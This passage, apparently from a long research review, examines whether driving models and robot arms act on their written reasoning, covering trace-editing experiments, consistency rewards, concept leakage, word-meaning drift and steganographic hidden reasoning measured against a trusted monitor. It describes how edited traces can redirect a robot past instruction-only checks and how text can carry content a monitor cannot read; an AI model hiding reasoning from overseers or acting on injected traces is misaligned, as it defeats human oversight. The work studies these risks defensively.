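| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

The paths of ORION and AutoVLA changed more when their text was missing than when it gave a different decision. Yet when AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, so its text and path may both follow that instruction. An operator who saw how often the two matched might reasonably but wrongly conclude that changing the text would change the route.

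### Driving models whose path responds to the text

Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting its reasoning text changed its path no more than paraphrasing the text did, but changing the stated decision shifted the path considerably. The model can evidently drive without its reasoning, yet it still responds when the reasoning calls for a different action.

Manalu and colleagues regard even the 19% as weak coupling. That judgement depends on what the change is compared with, and blinding a car is an extreme intervention. In absolute terms, rewriting the decision moved the end of the path about two metres further than paraphrasing it did, which is enough to matter on a road. But they measured only the size of the change, so the result doesn't establish that the car moved the way the new text called for.

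Nguyen and colleagues measured whether inserted reasoning traces made the car slow down or speed up. On an empty simulated road, they gave Alpamayo 1.5 a trace about a pedestrian, and its planned distance over the next two seconds fell by 0.35 metres. A trace about a stopped car cut it by 0.39 metres, and one that called for acceleration raised it by 0.08 metres. The effects accumulated as the car kept driving under the inserted text, and after 5.9 seconds with the trace about the stopped car, it was 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. They consider these effects upper bounds, since the simulator's images look unlike the real footage the model was trained on and may have weakened its vision. The earlier Alpamayo-R1 responded three to five times more weakly. Both Alpamayo models did worse than ORION on agreement in many of the scenarios, partly because the models kept writing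 that the car should brake after it had already slowed to a crawl.

Karnik and colleagues found a similar response on recorded driving scenes. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning trace gave the green light for going straight as the reason to accelerate, although the car was turning left and the arrow for its lane was yellow. With a corrected trace, the model predicted slowing towards a stop, and the distance between its best predicted path and the human driver's fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres. But in DeepThinkVLA, correcting a false claim that the gripper was already holding the cream cheese barely changed the next movements.

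Alpamayo 1.5's unedited text is a poorer guide to its steering. When its text described a planned move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes. The typical endpoints after "left" and "right" were one centimetre apart, compared with about seven metres for AutoVLA. One weakness is that the test used only the side on which the path ended, so a car that nudges left within its lane on a road that bends right counts as a mismatch. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* warns its annotators that a curving road moves the path sideways even when the car just keeps to its lane. But bends to the left and right should partly cancel out over 155 scenes, so a gap of one centimetre is still worrying.

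Manalu and colleagues also removed objects from the camera images. If a model's trace gave a stopped truck as its reason, for example, they erased the truck and had the model write a new trace and plan a new path. The new traces consistently stopped citing the missing object, so the text depended on what was in the image. The path didn't always change with the trace. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first planned to nudge right around a truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it should nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same.

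### Evidence from changed premises and better driving

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, ten of them built for driving, what affects the car in real street scenes. For example, they might ask what the car would do if the green light turned red. They also computed a suitable path for each of 1,000 altered scenes and compared the models' paths with it.

Across the models, answering questions correctly had almost no correlation with driving accurately. UniDrive-VLA drove most accurately in the unaltered scenes but came seventh on the questions. When the prompt described an altered scene, ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases and RecogDrive's in 89.0%. WiseAD did best, adapting its path well in 48.7% of cases.

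These results are less direct evidence than those from the edited traces. A model can answer questions about red lights incorrectly and still act on the sentence it writes before braking, and a correlation across 13 models doesn't show what happens inside any one of them. The scenes were also altered only in text, while the camera still showed a green light. A car that relies on its camera over a conflicting sentence isn't necessarily malfunctioning.

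In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Chembu and colleagues did replace traces. They took one scene, in which the car accelerates through a green light, and gave Alpamayo 1.5 five incompatible traces, including ones for emergency braking and for turning left. Its path didn't change, even when they also hid the camera images and the car's past movement. Another driving model, OpenREAD, responded to the traces only when the images were hidden.

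This contradicts the other results for Alpamayo 1.5. The evidence that its text matters comes from hundreds of recorded scenes and repeated drives on two simulated routes, so it outweighs a result from a single intersection. But an operator deals with one scene at a time, and a model that follows its text on average may still ignore it at the intersection where the operator is trying to stop the car.

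Developers first train a driving model to imitate recorded drives and reasoning traces, then often use reinforcement learning to improve its paths. If the car acts on its reasoning, better driving might be expected to come with better reasoning. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* tested this by comparing two versions of an Alpamayo model, saved before and after reinforcement learning, on 200 driving scenes. For each scene, a person judged whether the two versions' traces differed in substance and whether each trace fitted the image. The paper then checked which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

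Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the newer version had the better trace, but it also improved in scenes where neither trace fitted the image and in some where the older trace was better. When the two versions' traces were of similar quality, forward accuracy improved about as much whether or not the traces fitted the scene. The paper calls the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive, which seems right. The 200 scenes were split into six categories, some of them small, and nobody edited the traces to test their effect on the driving. Better driving with an unchanged trace could mean that the trace doesn't affect the path, or that the model has become better at turning the same trace into a path. The comparison does show that good driving can't be used as a sign of good reasoning.

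### A trace that can correct a robot can also misdirect it

An operator can correct a robot through its trace only if the robot's actions depend on the trace, and such a robot will also act on a wrong trace. In DeepThinkVLA, correct object names in the trace raised success by 47.8 points when the instruction was wrong, and wrong names lowered it by 20.8 points when the instruction was right. Trinh and colleagues treat these as two measurements of one property. They also cite a test of another policy, GraspVLA, with traces that didn't match the instructions. GraspVLA carried out the task in the trace in 94.2% of trials and the task in the instruction in none. Correcting that robot's trace should be very effective, but giving it the right instruction would not protect against a wrong trace.

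The policy itself can also produce the wrong text. On a quiet suburban route in the simulator, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there, got stuck and failed to finish in all four trials. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced its text with a trace that called for acceleration, it finished every time. The correction worked because the road was empty, and the same trace would have been dangerous if an animal had been there. In further tests, the researchers put real obstacles on the road and kept inserting text that described the road as clear. The text's influence on the car depended on how visually prominent the obstacle was.

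The camera therefore offers some protection against a bad correction, but this protection is weakest when something is hard to see, which is also when an operator's correction would be most valuable. If steam over the burner hides a hand, an arm that relies on its camera will ignore a true warning about the hand. But if the arm relies on its trace instead, it will turn the knob when an operator mistakenly writes that the burner is clear.

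Trinh and colleagues point out that the usual safeguards for text, such as filters and requests for confirmation, check the instruction but not the trace. If a robot acts on its trace, a change to the trace is in effect a new command and needs the same checks. These checks take time, and DeepThinkVLA writes a new trace every ten movements.

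## Methods for making actions match the stated reasoning

A robot may write "turn the knob" and then reach for the bowl. To fix such mismatches, researchers have tried filtering out movements that don't match the sentence, training the robot so that its sentences and movements agree, and correcting the sentence in the hope that the movement will change too.

### Checking movements against the plan before executing them

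Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a version of π0 to write plans. Each trace lists all the steps of the task, the steps already done and the step to do now. On familiar tasks the plans were reliable, and most failures came from the movements. The plan might call for picking up the soup while the arm grasped the cream cheese. But the policy draws its actions at random, so the same sentence can lead to different movements, some of which fit it better than others. Their method, SEAL, searches for one that fits:

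1. After writing a step, the policy generates ten candidate movement sequences. Each runs until the policy would stop to write again.
2. A simulator carries out each candidate in its own copy of the scene and produces a picture of the result.
3. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, receives a picture from the start of the task, the predicted final picture and the written step. It returns 1 if the step has been achieved and 0 if not. The robot executes the first candidate that gets a 1.

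If a share $p$ of the policy's candidates would achieve the step, the chance that at least one of $K$ candidates does is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

With ten candidates, the chance that at least one follows the text is 97% if $p = 0.3$ and 18% if $p = 0.02$. If $p = 0$, the chance is zero for any number of candidates, so SEAL can only help a policy that sometimes follows its text.

On ten long tasks from its training data, the robot succeeded 94% to 97% of the time. SEAL helped more on new combinations of familiar skills, where checking ten candidates instead of one improved success by 15%. When Wu and colleagues changed the camera angle and background, success fell to 45%, still the best of the four methods they compared. Checking ten candidates took 347 milliseconds, mostly spent waiting for GPT-4o.

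The predictions in these experiments came from the same simulator the robot was acting in, so they were about as good as predictions can be. A physical robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of the kitchen, and either would make mistakes. GPT-4o also misjudges some images, especially when the gripper is barely touching an object or something blocks the view.

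In SEAL, the written step has an influence that the policy can't bypass, because GPT-4o uses the step to choose among the policy's candidate movements. If an operator changed "turn the knob" to "open the drawer", GPT-4o should reject every candidate that only turned the knob. But the policy might not produce a candidate that opened the drawer, because it also receives the original instruction. GPT-4o also gets only a first and a last picture, so it could approve a movement in which the arm knocks a pan handle on its way to the knob.

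### Rewarding agreement in training

*Alpamayo-R1* describes how NVIDIA tried to train a driving model to act on its written reasoning. After learning from recorded drives, the model sometimes wrote that the car should stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but planned a path that stopped and never resumed. NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several reasoning traces and paths for each scene, and training makes those with above-average rewards more probable.

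One part of the reward is for consistency. A program converts the planned path into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and searches the trace for the intended behaviour. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match and 0 otherwise. A trace with no recognisable decision also gets 0. NVIDIA tested combinations of rewards on a small version of the model:

| Training | Consistency | Reasoning score (0–5) | Path error | Close encounters |
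|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.62 | 3.1 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With a reward for reasoning quality | 0.53 | 4.5 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With rewards for reasoning and consistency | 0.85 | 4.5 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With rewards for reasoning, consistency and safety | 0.83 | 4.4 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

The second row shows that improving a readout's text can make it a less reliable guide to what the car does. Another AI model graded the traces against reference traces, and the grades rose by almost half, but the car's path matched the text less often than before. Adding the consistency reward reversed that decline and also made the paths more accurate. It did not reduce close encounters with other road users, which fell clearly only with a separate safety reward.

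A model can earn the consistency reward by changing its path to fit the text or its text to fit the path, so a higher score doesn't establish that the car acts on the words. There is some evidence that training for consistency might make it do so. Alpamayo 1.5, which had further reinforcement learning to improve agreement between text and path, responded to inserted traces much more strongly than Alpamayo-R1. Nguyen and colleagues credit that training, but Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, and nobody has separated the effects of these three changes. Alpamayo 1.5's steering still barely followed "left" and "right" in Manalu and colleagues' test.

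### The Pinocchio critic

NVIDIA's rules compare only the decision with the path, so a trace can pass them even if its reason for braking is a pedestrian who isn't there. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* therefore trains a critic, Pinocchio, to check the whole chain from observation to action. Pinocchio is a vision-language model with about four billion parameters. The paper's consistency check links the image, description, justification, decision and path in five pairs, and Pinocchio estimates the probability that each pair is consistent. Two of the pairs test whether the path carries out the decision and whether it matches what the justification describes, such as slowing down.

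Its training set had 40,000 examples, half of them with deliberate errors, such as a justification taken from a different scene. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each link as consistent or inconsistent. In a check on 100 traces, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link.

The driving model then learns from a combined reward:

$$r = -\text{ADE} + \sum_{e=1}^{5} \log P_e + r_{\text{format}}$$

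ADE is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's, $P_e$ is Pinocchio's probability for link $e$, and $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for a correctly laid-out answer and −10 otherwise. The logarithm gives a single broken link a large penalty. If all five probabilities are 0.9, their logarithms sum to −0.53. If one of them drops to 0.01, the sum falls to −5.03, which is the same penalty as adding 4.5 metres to the ADE.

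The model trained on American roads and was tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, with Gemini judging consistency:

| Reward | Path error | All five links hold | Decision to path | Justification to path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path accuracy only | 4.169 m | 43.4% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| A judge's comparison with reference traces | 4.282 m | 57.5% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio | 4.324 m | 61.4% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

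Compared with training on path accuracy alone, Pinocchio raised overall consistency by 18 percentage points and increased path error by less than 4%. Since Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and scored the results, some of the gain may come from learning patterns in Gemini's judgments. The model trained with the other judge also described the scene more accurately, with descriptions that matched the image in 76.9% of cases, against 69.2% with Pinocchio. The match between description and image is particularly important to an operator looking for a hazard the car has missed.

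In a second test, Gemini added hazards such as fires, wrong-way cars and fallen cyclists to 66 road images. A model succeeded if its text and path both responded to the hazard and matched each other. The model trained with Pinocchio succeeded in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%. Both results are poor, and the difference, about five scenes against three, is too small to establish which model is better.

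The separate scores for text and path are more informative about oversight. With Pinocchio training, the path responded appropriately to the hazard in 31.8% of the 66 scenes, but the text identified it properly in only 18.2%. So in at least nine scenes, Gemini judged the path appropriate but not the text. Some of those path changes may have been luck, but the rest suggest that information about the hazard reached the path without passing through the text, even in a model trained for consistency.

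### Measuring the movement

In *From Reasoning to Action*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have a robot arm write a numerical reasoning trace giving how far the gripper will move and rotate, whether it will open or close, and where it will end up in the camera image. A program can compare most of these values directly with what the arm does, so the method avoids asking a judge whether a sentence fits a movement.

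The part of their policy that produces actions starts from random numbers and refines them into eight movements. Some starting numbers lead to movements that fit the trace better than others, and the method, CoRAct, trains a small network to pick good ones. For each trace it tries eight starts and scores the results with

$$R = -\sum_k \lambda_k e_k + \lambda_{\text{vis}}\, e^{-d/\tau}$$

The errors $e_k$ compare the position, rotation and gripper commands with the trace. For the last term, an image model without access to the trace predicts what the camera will show after the movement, and a detector finds the gripper in the predicted image. The distance between the gripper and the point given in the trace is $d$. The $\lambda$s and $\tau$ set how much each part counts. The rest of the policy, including the part that writes the trace, is frozen, so training can't improve the score by making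 the trace vaguer.

Agreement between the stated and actual gripper commands rose from 69.8% to 91.8%, and the average position error fell from 0.401 to 0.171 cm. The success rate rose less, from 47.5% to 51.8% on one simulated benchmark and from 73.5% to 75.5% on another.

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, correct the arm's traces when they were wrong. On a flower-arranging task, corrections raised success from 24% to 52% without CoRAct's training and from 26% to 66% with it. On a task with chemistry tubes, they raised success from 22% to 40% without the training and from 30% to 52% with it. The arm already acted on its traces without the training, and the training seems to have made it do so more, though two tasks are limited evidence for that.

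The drawback is a less informative readout, because a person can't tell from these numbers, or from the arm's raw movement commands, which object the arm is going for. Zhang and colleagues leave aligning sub-goals and longer plans to future work.

### Steering the text while the robot writes

Karnik and colleagues leave the policy unchanged and intervene in its writing. Their method, TRUST, uses a separate value model to estimate, from the observation $o$ and the text so far $r_{<t}$, whether the finished trace will be correct:

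$$V(o, r_{<t}) = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid o, r_{<t})$$

Here $Y = 1$ means that the trace describes the scene correctly and proposes suitable behaviour. The training data for the value model came from sampling six traces per scene and keeping the scenes where the traces contradicted one another. A vision-language model labelled each trace.

While the estimate stays above a threshold, the policy writes as usual. When it falls below, TRUST takes the ten most probable next words or word fragments and has the value model score each one as if the policy had already written it. The next word $w$ then comes from the adjusted probabilities

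$$\pi_{\text{TRUST}}(w) \propto \pi(w)\, \exp\!\big[\beta\,(g(w) - \bar g)\big]$$

where $\pi(w)$ is the policy's own probability, $g(w)$ is the log-odds of a correct trace after adding $w$, $\bar g$ is the average over the ten candidates, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the steering.

In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that the car should nudge left around a stopped vehicle that didn't exist. With TRUST, it wrote that the car should stop for the stop sign ahead. The formula could produce such a change. Suppose the policy gives "nudge" a probability of 0.7 and "stop" 0.2, and the log-odds for "stop" are 0.2 higher than for "nudge". With $\beta = 15$, the value used for driving, the formula multiplies the odds of "stop" over "nudge" by $e^{3}$, or about 20. If these were the only candidates, the policy would write "stop" 85% of the time.

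TRUST raised the share of correct driving traces from 75.9% to 90.0%. Karnik and colleagues then let the model drive in 888 simulated clips. They paid special attention to 300 hard ones, in which the car without TRUST had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path. In these, the collision rate fell from 15.33% to 10.67%, a reduction of 30.4%. Over all 888 clips, it fell only from 16.22% to 15.32%, which was not statistically significant. Converting the percentages to counts gives:

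| Clips | Collisions without TRUST | Collisions with TRUST |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hard clips | 46 | 32 |
| The other 588 | 98 | 104 |
| All 888 | 144 | 136 |

The 30.4% therefore doesn't show a general effect. Choosing clips in which the first run went badly also favours any second run, because some of the bad luck won't repeat. A comparison method, which had the model write four complete traces and used the one the value model rated highest, partly controls for this. Its collision rate on the hard clips stayed at 15.33%, so TRUST probably did prevent some collisions there. Close encounters without a collision rose from 5% to 6% on the same clips.

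Karnik and colleagues also measured how much the car slowed after braking statements. They searched traces for words like "stop" and "yield", then compared the car's speed over the half second before each statement with the lowest of three half-second averages in the next second. The average change per statement grew by only about 27%. The "total speed change" they report grew much more, from −8.4 to −24.0 metres per second, because it is a sum over statements and the number of statements rose from 2,701 to 6,066.

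The paper doesn't specify whether the sum covers all the hard clips or is an average per clip. If it covers all of them, each statement came before a slowdown of about three millimetres per second, which is implausibly small. If it is an average per clip, the slowdown per statement was 0.9 metres per second without TRUST and 1.2 with it. In that case, the car braked more with TRUST mainly because it wrote about braking more often. The average amount by which it exceeded the recorded driver's speed also fell, from 2.57 to 2.27 metres per second. Since TRUST changes only the text, these differences are further evidence that Alpamayo 1.5 acts on what it writes.

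TRUST improved the robot arm's traces just as much. DeepThinkVLA's claims about what the gripper was holding were correct 90.2% of the time, up from 69.3%, and its choices of action were correct 85.9% of the time, up from 68.8%. Yet its success rate went from 78.86% to 78.26%, as TRUST turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. The fingers moved in the stated direction in 14.0% of cases, up from 9.0%, but they moved about as often as before. One explanation is that the corrected text better described movements the arm would have made anyway.

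TRUST adds about 81% to Alpamayo 1.5's computing time, because the value model scores candidate words. Each driving step took about 2.3 seconds on the data-centre chip used for the comparison.

### Agreement without dependence

SEAL, Pinocchio and TRUST each rely on a learned judge, which can accept plausible text even when the policy computes its action without using that text. Neither a better judge nor NVIDIA's fixed rules would solve this, because text can match an action without influencing it, as happened with ORION.

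*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* accepts the objection but defends using a consistency check on practical grounds. It considers overwriting traces generally impractical as a direct training goal, while a consistency check at least removes traces that contradict the action.

Wu and colleagues avoid much of the problem by defining a robot as faithful if its actions reliably bring about what its plan describes, however it computes them. An operator can use such a plan to predict what the arm will do next, but an investigator can't rely on it to explain why the arm acted. Karnik and colleagues treat correct text and responsive behaviour as separate properties and test both. They also warn that strong steering could exploit errors in the value model and produce incorrect text that scores well.

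A reward can also target dependence directly. One of the alternatives to Pinocchio in the same paper compares how probable the model finds its planned path under its own trace and under five traces written for different manoeuvres:

$$r_{\text{swap}} = \tanh\!\Big(10\,\Big[\,p(a \mid o, z) - \tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} p(a \mid o, \tilde z_k)\Big]\Big)$$

A model that ignores its text assigns the path the same probability under every trace and receives zero reward. Training with this reward left overall consistency at 43.9%, about the same as training on path accuracy alone. But consistency does not measure whether the path depends on the trace, which is what the reward encourages. The paper reports no experiment that replaced the trained model's traces to see whether the car followed the new ones.

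## Whether the words keep their ordinary meaning

A policy can depend on its text without depending on what the text means. When Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the words of the driving model ORION's trace, the model still planned to slow down just as much. An operator who edits a trace needs words such as "knob" and "clear" to have roughly the same meaning inside the robot as they have between people.

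If the robot at the stove writes "the burner is clear" while a dishcloth lies on it, the statement is false, but its words have kept their meaning, so an operator with a camera can catch the mistake. Leakage is harder to notice. The entry "hand near the burner: 0.83" might also carry information about steam, and the last stage might use it. In semantic drift, training gradually changes what a word does. If the stove was on the right in every training kitchen, "stove" could become a signal to reach right. In steganography, a harmless remark about the lighting would also carry the knob setting, in a form that only the part moving the arm could use.

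False statements, leakage and drift can all result from ordinary errors and ordinary training, without anything like intent. A false statement could also be a lie, but the operator would see the same sentence either way. In everyday use, steganography implies that someone is trying to hide something. But training that penalises certain readable content could lead a neural network to produce text with hidden information without any plan to deceive, so the most useful definition is based on effects rather than motives.

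### Why 0.83 can carry more than "yes"

Most concept bottlenecks pass on probabilities. A person reads 0.83 for "hand near the burner" as "probably yes". But the network might output 0.83 when steam blurs the hand and 0.97 when the air is clear, and the last stage could learn to treat 0.83 as a sign of boiling water, which isn't on the list of concepts. A probability given to two decimals has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to 6.7 bits of information, compared with at most one bit for a yes-or-no entry.

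*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that this extra information appears even when training does not encourage it. The researchers removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits. They trained one network to output the probabilities that a digit was a four or a five, although the true answer was always no. They then trained a second network to predict from those two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. Half the digits were odd, so the true answers would have allowed only 50% accuracy, but the network reached 69%. The probability of "four" depends on how much a picture looks like a four, so it also reflects the picture's general shape. The first network had finished training before the odd-or-even task began, so that task could not have influenced what it learned to output.

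When the list lacks something the task needs, training the part that fills in the entries together with the part that uses them can cause the entries to carry information their names don't describe. In one test, the answer depended on three unrelated yes-or-no facts, but the bottleneck had entries for only two. A network given the true values of those two scored 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The bottleneck model scored 0.999 because the numbers named after those two facts also carried information about the third.

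### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing the network's number for a concept, $\hat c_i$, with the true label $c_i$:

$$\text{leakage}_i = \frac{\max\{\,I(\hat c_i;\, y) - I(c_i;\, y),\; 0\,\}}{H(y)}$$

Here $y$ is the correct output, $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about it, and $I$ is the amount of that uncertainty that knowing a value removes. If knowing whether a hand is present removes 30% of the uncertainty about turning the knob, and the network's number for "hand" removes 45%, the score is 0.15. A second score measures whether the network's numbers for two concepts share more information with each other than the concepts' true values do.

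High accuracy doesn't show that a model's concepts keep their ordinary meaning. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of coloured shapes, and the models differed only in how heavily training penalised concept errors. Both got essentially every concept and answer right. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concept values with the true ones, one model stayed perfect and the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. The second model's predicted values had been on the correct side of 0.5, but its last stage relied on their exact size. An operator could therefore ruin that model's decisions by entering only correct concept values.

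Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and the accuracy lost after corrections ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Giving the concept labels more weight reduced leakage, but never to zero.

A low score isn't always a good sign. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores between 0.052 and 0.108 for three designs and 0.0017 for a fourth. The fourth design predicts its answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so an operator who overwrote a concept would not change the answer.

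*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tests for leakage by training models on shuffled concept labels. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance. Models that round their concepts to yes or no stayed at or near chance. A label-free model, which works without human concept labels, was almost as accurate with shuffled labels as with the true ones. Giving it the correct value of every concept sharply lowered its accuracy. These results count against letting a language model write the list of kitchen hazards and trusting the names it chooses.

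### Rounding the concepts

A hard concept is one that the system rounds to 0 or 1 before the last stage receives it, which removes the extra digits. In independent training, the last stage learns only from true labels, so it never learns to exploit those digits. Parisini and colleagues found no leakage significantly above zero on any dataset they tested when they used both measures.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that rounding can discard useful detail. In the stove example, suppose the network outputs 0.95 for the gripper on the knob, 0.8 for the pan and 0.4 for a hand half hidden by steam. With the earlier weights, the chance of turning the knob is 56%. If the system rounds the three values to 1, 1 and 0, it discards the evidence of a hand, and the chance rises to 95%.

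Rounding doesn't fully prevent leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the pictures. Each concept splits the pictures into two groups, and many splits together narrow down what a picture shows. Parisini and colleagues' score wouldn't count this as leakage, since the true labels carry the same information.

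*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against eliminating leakage, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model without leakage will therefore be too inaccurate to use. On a bird-identification task with only 22 concepts, an independently trained model got 47.6% right. A model with 500 additional unlabelled numbers got 73.3% right and also responded better to corrections. The extra numbers did no harm because training had penalized wrong answers given after all the concepts had been corrected. Without that penalty, some leaky models hardly responded to corrections at all.

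This is good evidence that leakage and useful corrections can coexist, but weaker support for leakage in a robot that someone has to supervise. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. But if the last stage receives only rounded entries, an operator can at least use the list to work out what that stage will do. If it receives 500 unlabelled numbers, the operator can't. The bird task doesn't test whether anyone could foresee a mistake.

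### How words drift during training

Words can lose their ordinary meaning when engineers jointly train the part that writes and the part that acts, and reward them only for results. Jacob and colleagues analysed this with a signalling game in which an instructor tells an executor which coloured button to push for a given shape. The reward depends only on the shape and the button, so a pair that swaps the meanings of "push red" and "push blue" gets the same reward as a pair that uses them normally.

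In the first version of the game, the triangle calls for red and the square for blue. Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor sends "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square, and let $\theta_E$ be the probability that the executor pushes the button named in the message. The pair succeeds if both follow the ordinary meaning or both reverse it, so with a reward of 1 for each success the average reward is

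$$J = \theta_I\theta_E + (1-\theta_I)(1-\theta_E)$$

Training in small steps towards higher reward changes each probability according to the other:

$$\frac{d\theta_I}{dt} \propto \theta_E - \tfrac12, \qquad \frac{d\theta_E}{dt} \propto \theta_I - \tfrac12$$

Adding the two shows that $\theta_I + \theta_E$ always moves away from 1. If the sum starts below 1, both probabilities end at zero. An executor that has learned from people might start at 0.6, meaning it is right more often than not. If the instructor starts at 0.3, the sum is 0.9, and training produces a pair with a perfect score even though the executor pushes blue whenever the message is "push red".

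Jacob and colleagues prove that a second task can prevent this. In the new task, the triangle calls for blue and the square for red. It has its own instructor, but the executor is the same. The executor's probability now changes in proportion to the difference between the two instructors:

$$\frac{d\theta_E}{dt} \propto \theta_{I1} - \theta_{I2}$$

The instructors start alike, so at first the effects of their habits on the executor cancel and it doesn't change. Because the executor already leans towards the ordinary meaning, the first instructor earns more by sending "push red" for triangles and the second by sending it for squares. The difference between their habits then becomes positive, and the executor moves further towards the ordinary meaning. This holds wherever the instructors start, provided they start alike and $\theta_E$ starts above one half. The proof covers only players with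 a single adjustable number each.

They then tried the idea with neural networks in the strategy game from Hu and colleagues. The instructor still picked from a fixed list of human-written instructions, so the sentences stayed fluent even if their meaning changed. The instructor and executor first learned to imitate people, then trained together on wins and losses. One executor trained on a single version of the game, while another trained on three versions with different unit strengths and a separate instructor for each version.

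To measure drift, Jacob and colleagues told each executor to build a certain unit and recorded which unit it built. The probabilities of building the wrong unit, summed over the unit types, came to 2.98 after training on one version of the game and 1.98 after training on three, a reduction of about a third. The meaning of "swordman" was especially unstable. Spearmen are slightly stronger in this game, so an executor that built spearmen when told to build swordmen won more often. Similarly, a kitchen robot rewarded for speed during training could learn to ignore "gently" in "turn the knob gently", because moving its arm slowly would reduce its reward.

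A second test paired each executor with an instructor that had only imitated people. In the original game, the executor trained on three versions of the game won 60.7% of its matches, and the executor trained on one version won 48.4%. The first executor may simply have been the better player, which weakens this evidence. With their own instructors, the two had won 76.5% and 65.7%, so both lost about the same amount in the swap.

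Training on many household tasks could also help keep a robot's words to their ordinary meanings, since a policy that uses "stove" to mean "reach right" fails in any kitchen with the stove on the left. Rewards for consistency between text and action can help too, as long as the rule or model that checks the text uses the ordinary meanings.

### Text that is more useful to one reader than another

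Older definitions of steganography compare a suspicious text with innocent ones. That requires a collection of texts known to be innocent, which nobody has for the reasoning of a language model. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, compare how much the text helps two readers. The receiver can decode any hidden content. The sentinel is a trusted reader of similar ability who doesn't know the code. Both answer the same question, with and without the text $Z$:

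$$I_{\text{rec}} = U_{\text{rec}}(Y \mid X, Z) - U_{\text{rec}}(Y \mid X)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{steg}} = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}$$

$X$ is what both readers already know, $Y$ is the right answer, and $U$ is the best average score a reader can achieve. The sentinel's gain, $I_{\text{sen}}$, has the same form as the receiver's. A positive gap $\Delta_{\text{steg}}$ counts as steganography.

Suppose the part of the robot that controls the arm and a separate model each predict whether the arm will turn the knob to high or low. Without the trace, each is right half the time. With it, the part that controls the arm is right 90% of the time and the separate model 60%. Their gains are 40 and 10 points, so the gap is 30 points. If the trace contained "turn the knob to high" in plain words, both would gain equally and there would be no gap.

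Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models they had trained to write in a secret code. When both readers knew the code, the gap was about zero. When the sentinel didn't know the code, the text was 92% less useful to it than to the reader that did. In another test, a model's text carried information through its style, but an ordinary model could use that information just as well, so the gap wasn't positive.

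The measure can't separate hidden content from a difference in ability, because a weak sentinel may fail to follow honest text. A gap that persists with several capable sentinels is better evidence of hidden content. The auditor also has to ask the right question, since a test about the knob would miss a hidden message about the oven timer. The test would also miss any effect that appears only after it ends. Replaying traces safely would be harder for a robot than for a chatbot and would probably require a simulator.

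In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026), language models readily learned to hide information they already had, but most failed to learn to work through a problem step by step inside text that appeared to be about something else. When direct training on examples did teach hidden reasoning, it took at least twice as long as teaching models to hide messages. The exception was a cover task that gave models unusual freedom in what to write, where they learned hidden reasoning under every training method. According to Schulz and colleagues, nobody has yet observed hidden reasoning of this kind in a production model.

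That is only partly reassuring for robots. When one network writes a plan and another carries it out, hiding a knob's position in the plan would mean passing a secret message, which is the easier skill. In a partial bottleneck, the second network already gets the position from the camera, so hiding it in the text would do little to improve performance in training. In a strict bottleneck, the words are the only route, so I expect more pressure to load them with extra meaning, as happens with concepts when their list is incomplete.

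Both papers are about language models, and neither reports steganography in a physical system. The experiments on leakage used pictures and data tables, and those on drift used games.

### Rewriting the text or freezing its reader

One defence is to have a separate model paraphrase the trace before the arm's controller receives it. This should preserve the meaning but remove anything that depended on the exact wording. It also tests whether the wording mattered, since a drop in performance suggests that it did. But Anwar and colleagues caution that some codes survive paraphrasing, and that performance can also drop because the paraphraser left out a legitimate step. They had more success with a paraphraser trained to shrink the gap without changing the receiver's answers. It nearly closed the gap by making the content usable for the sentinel as well.

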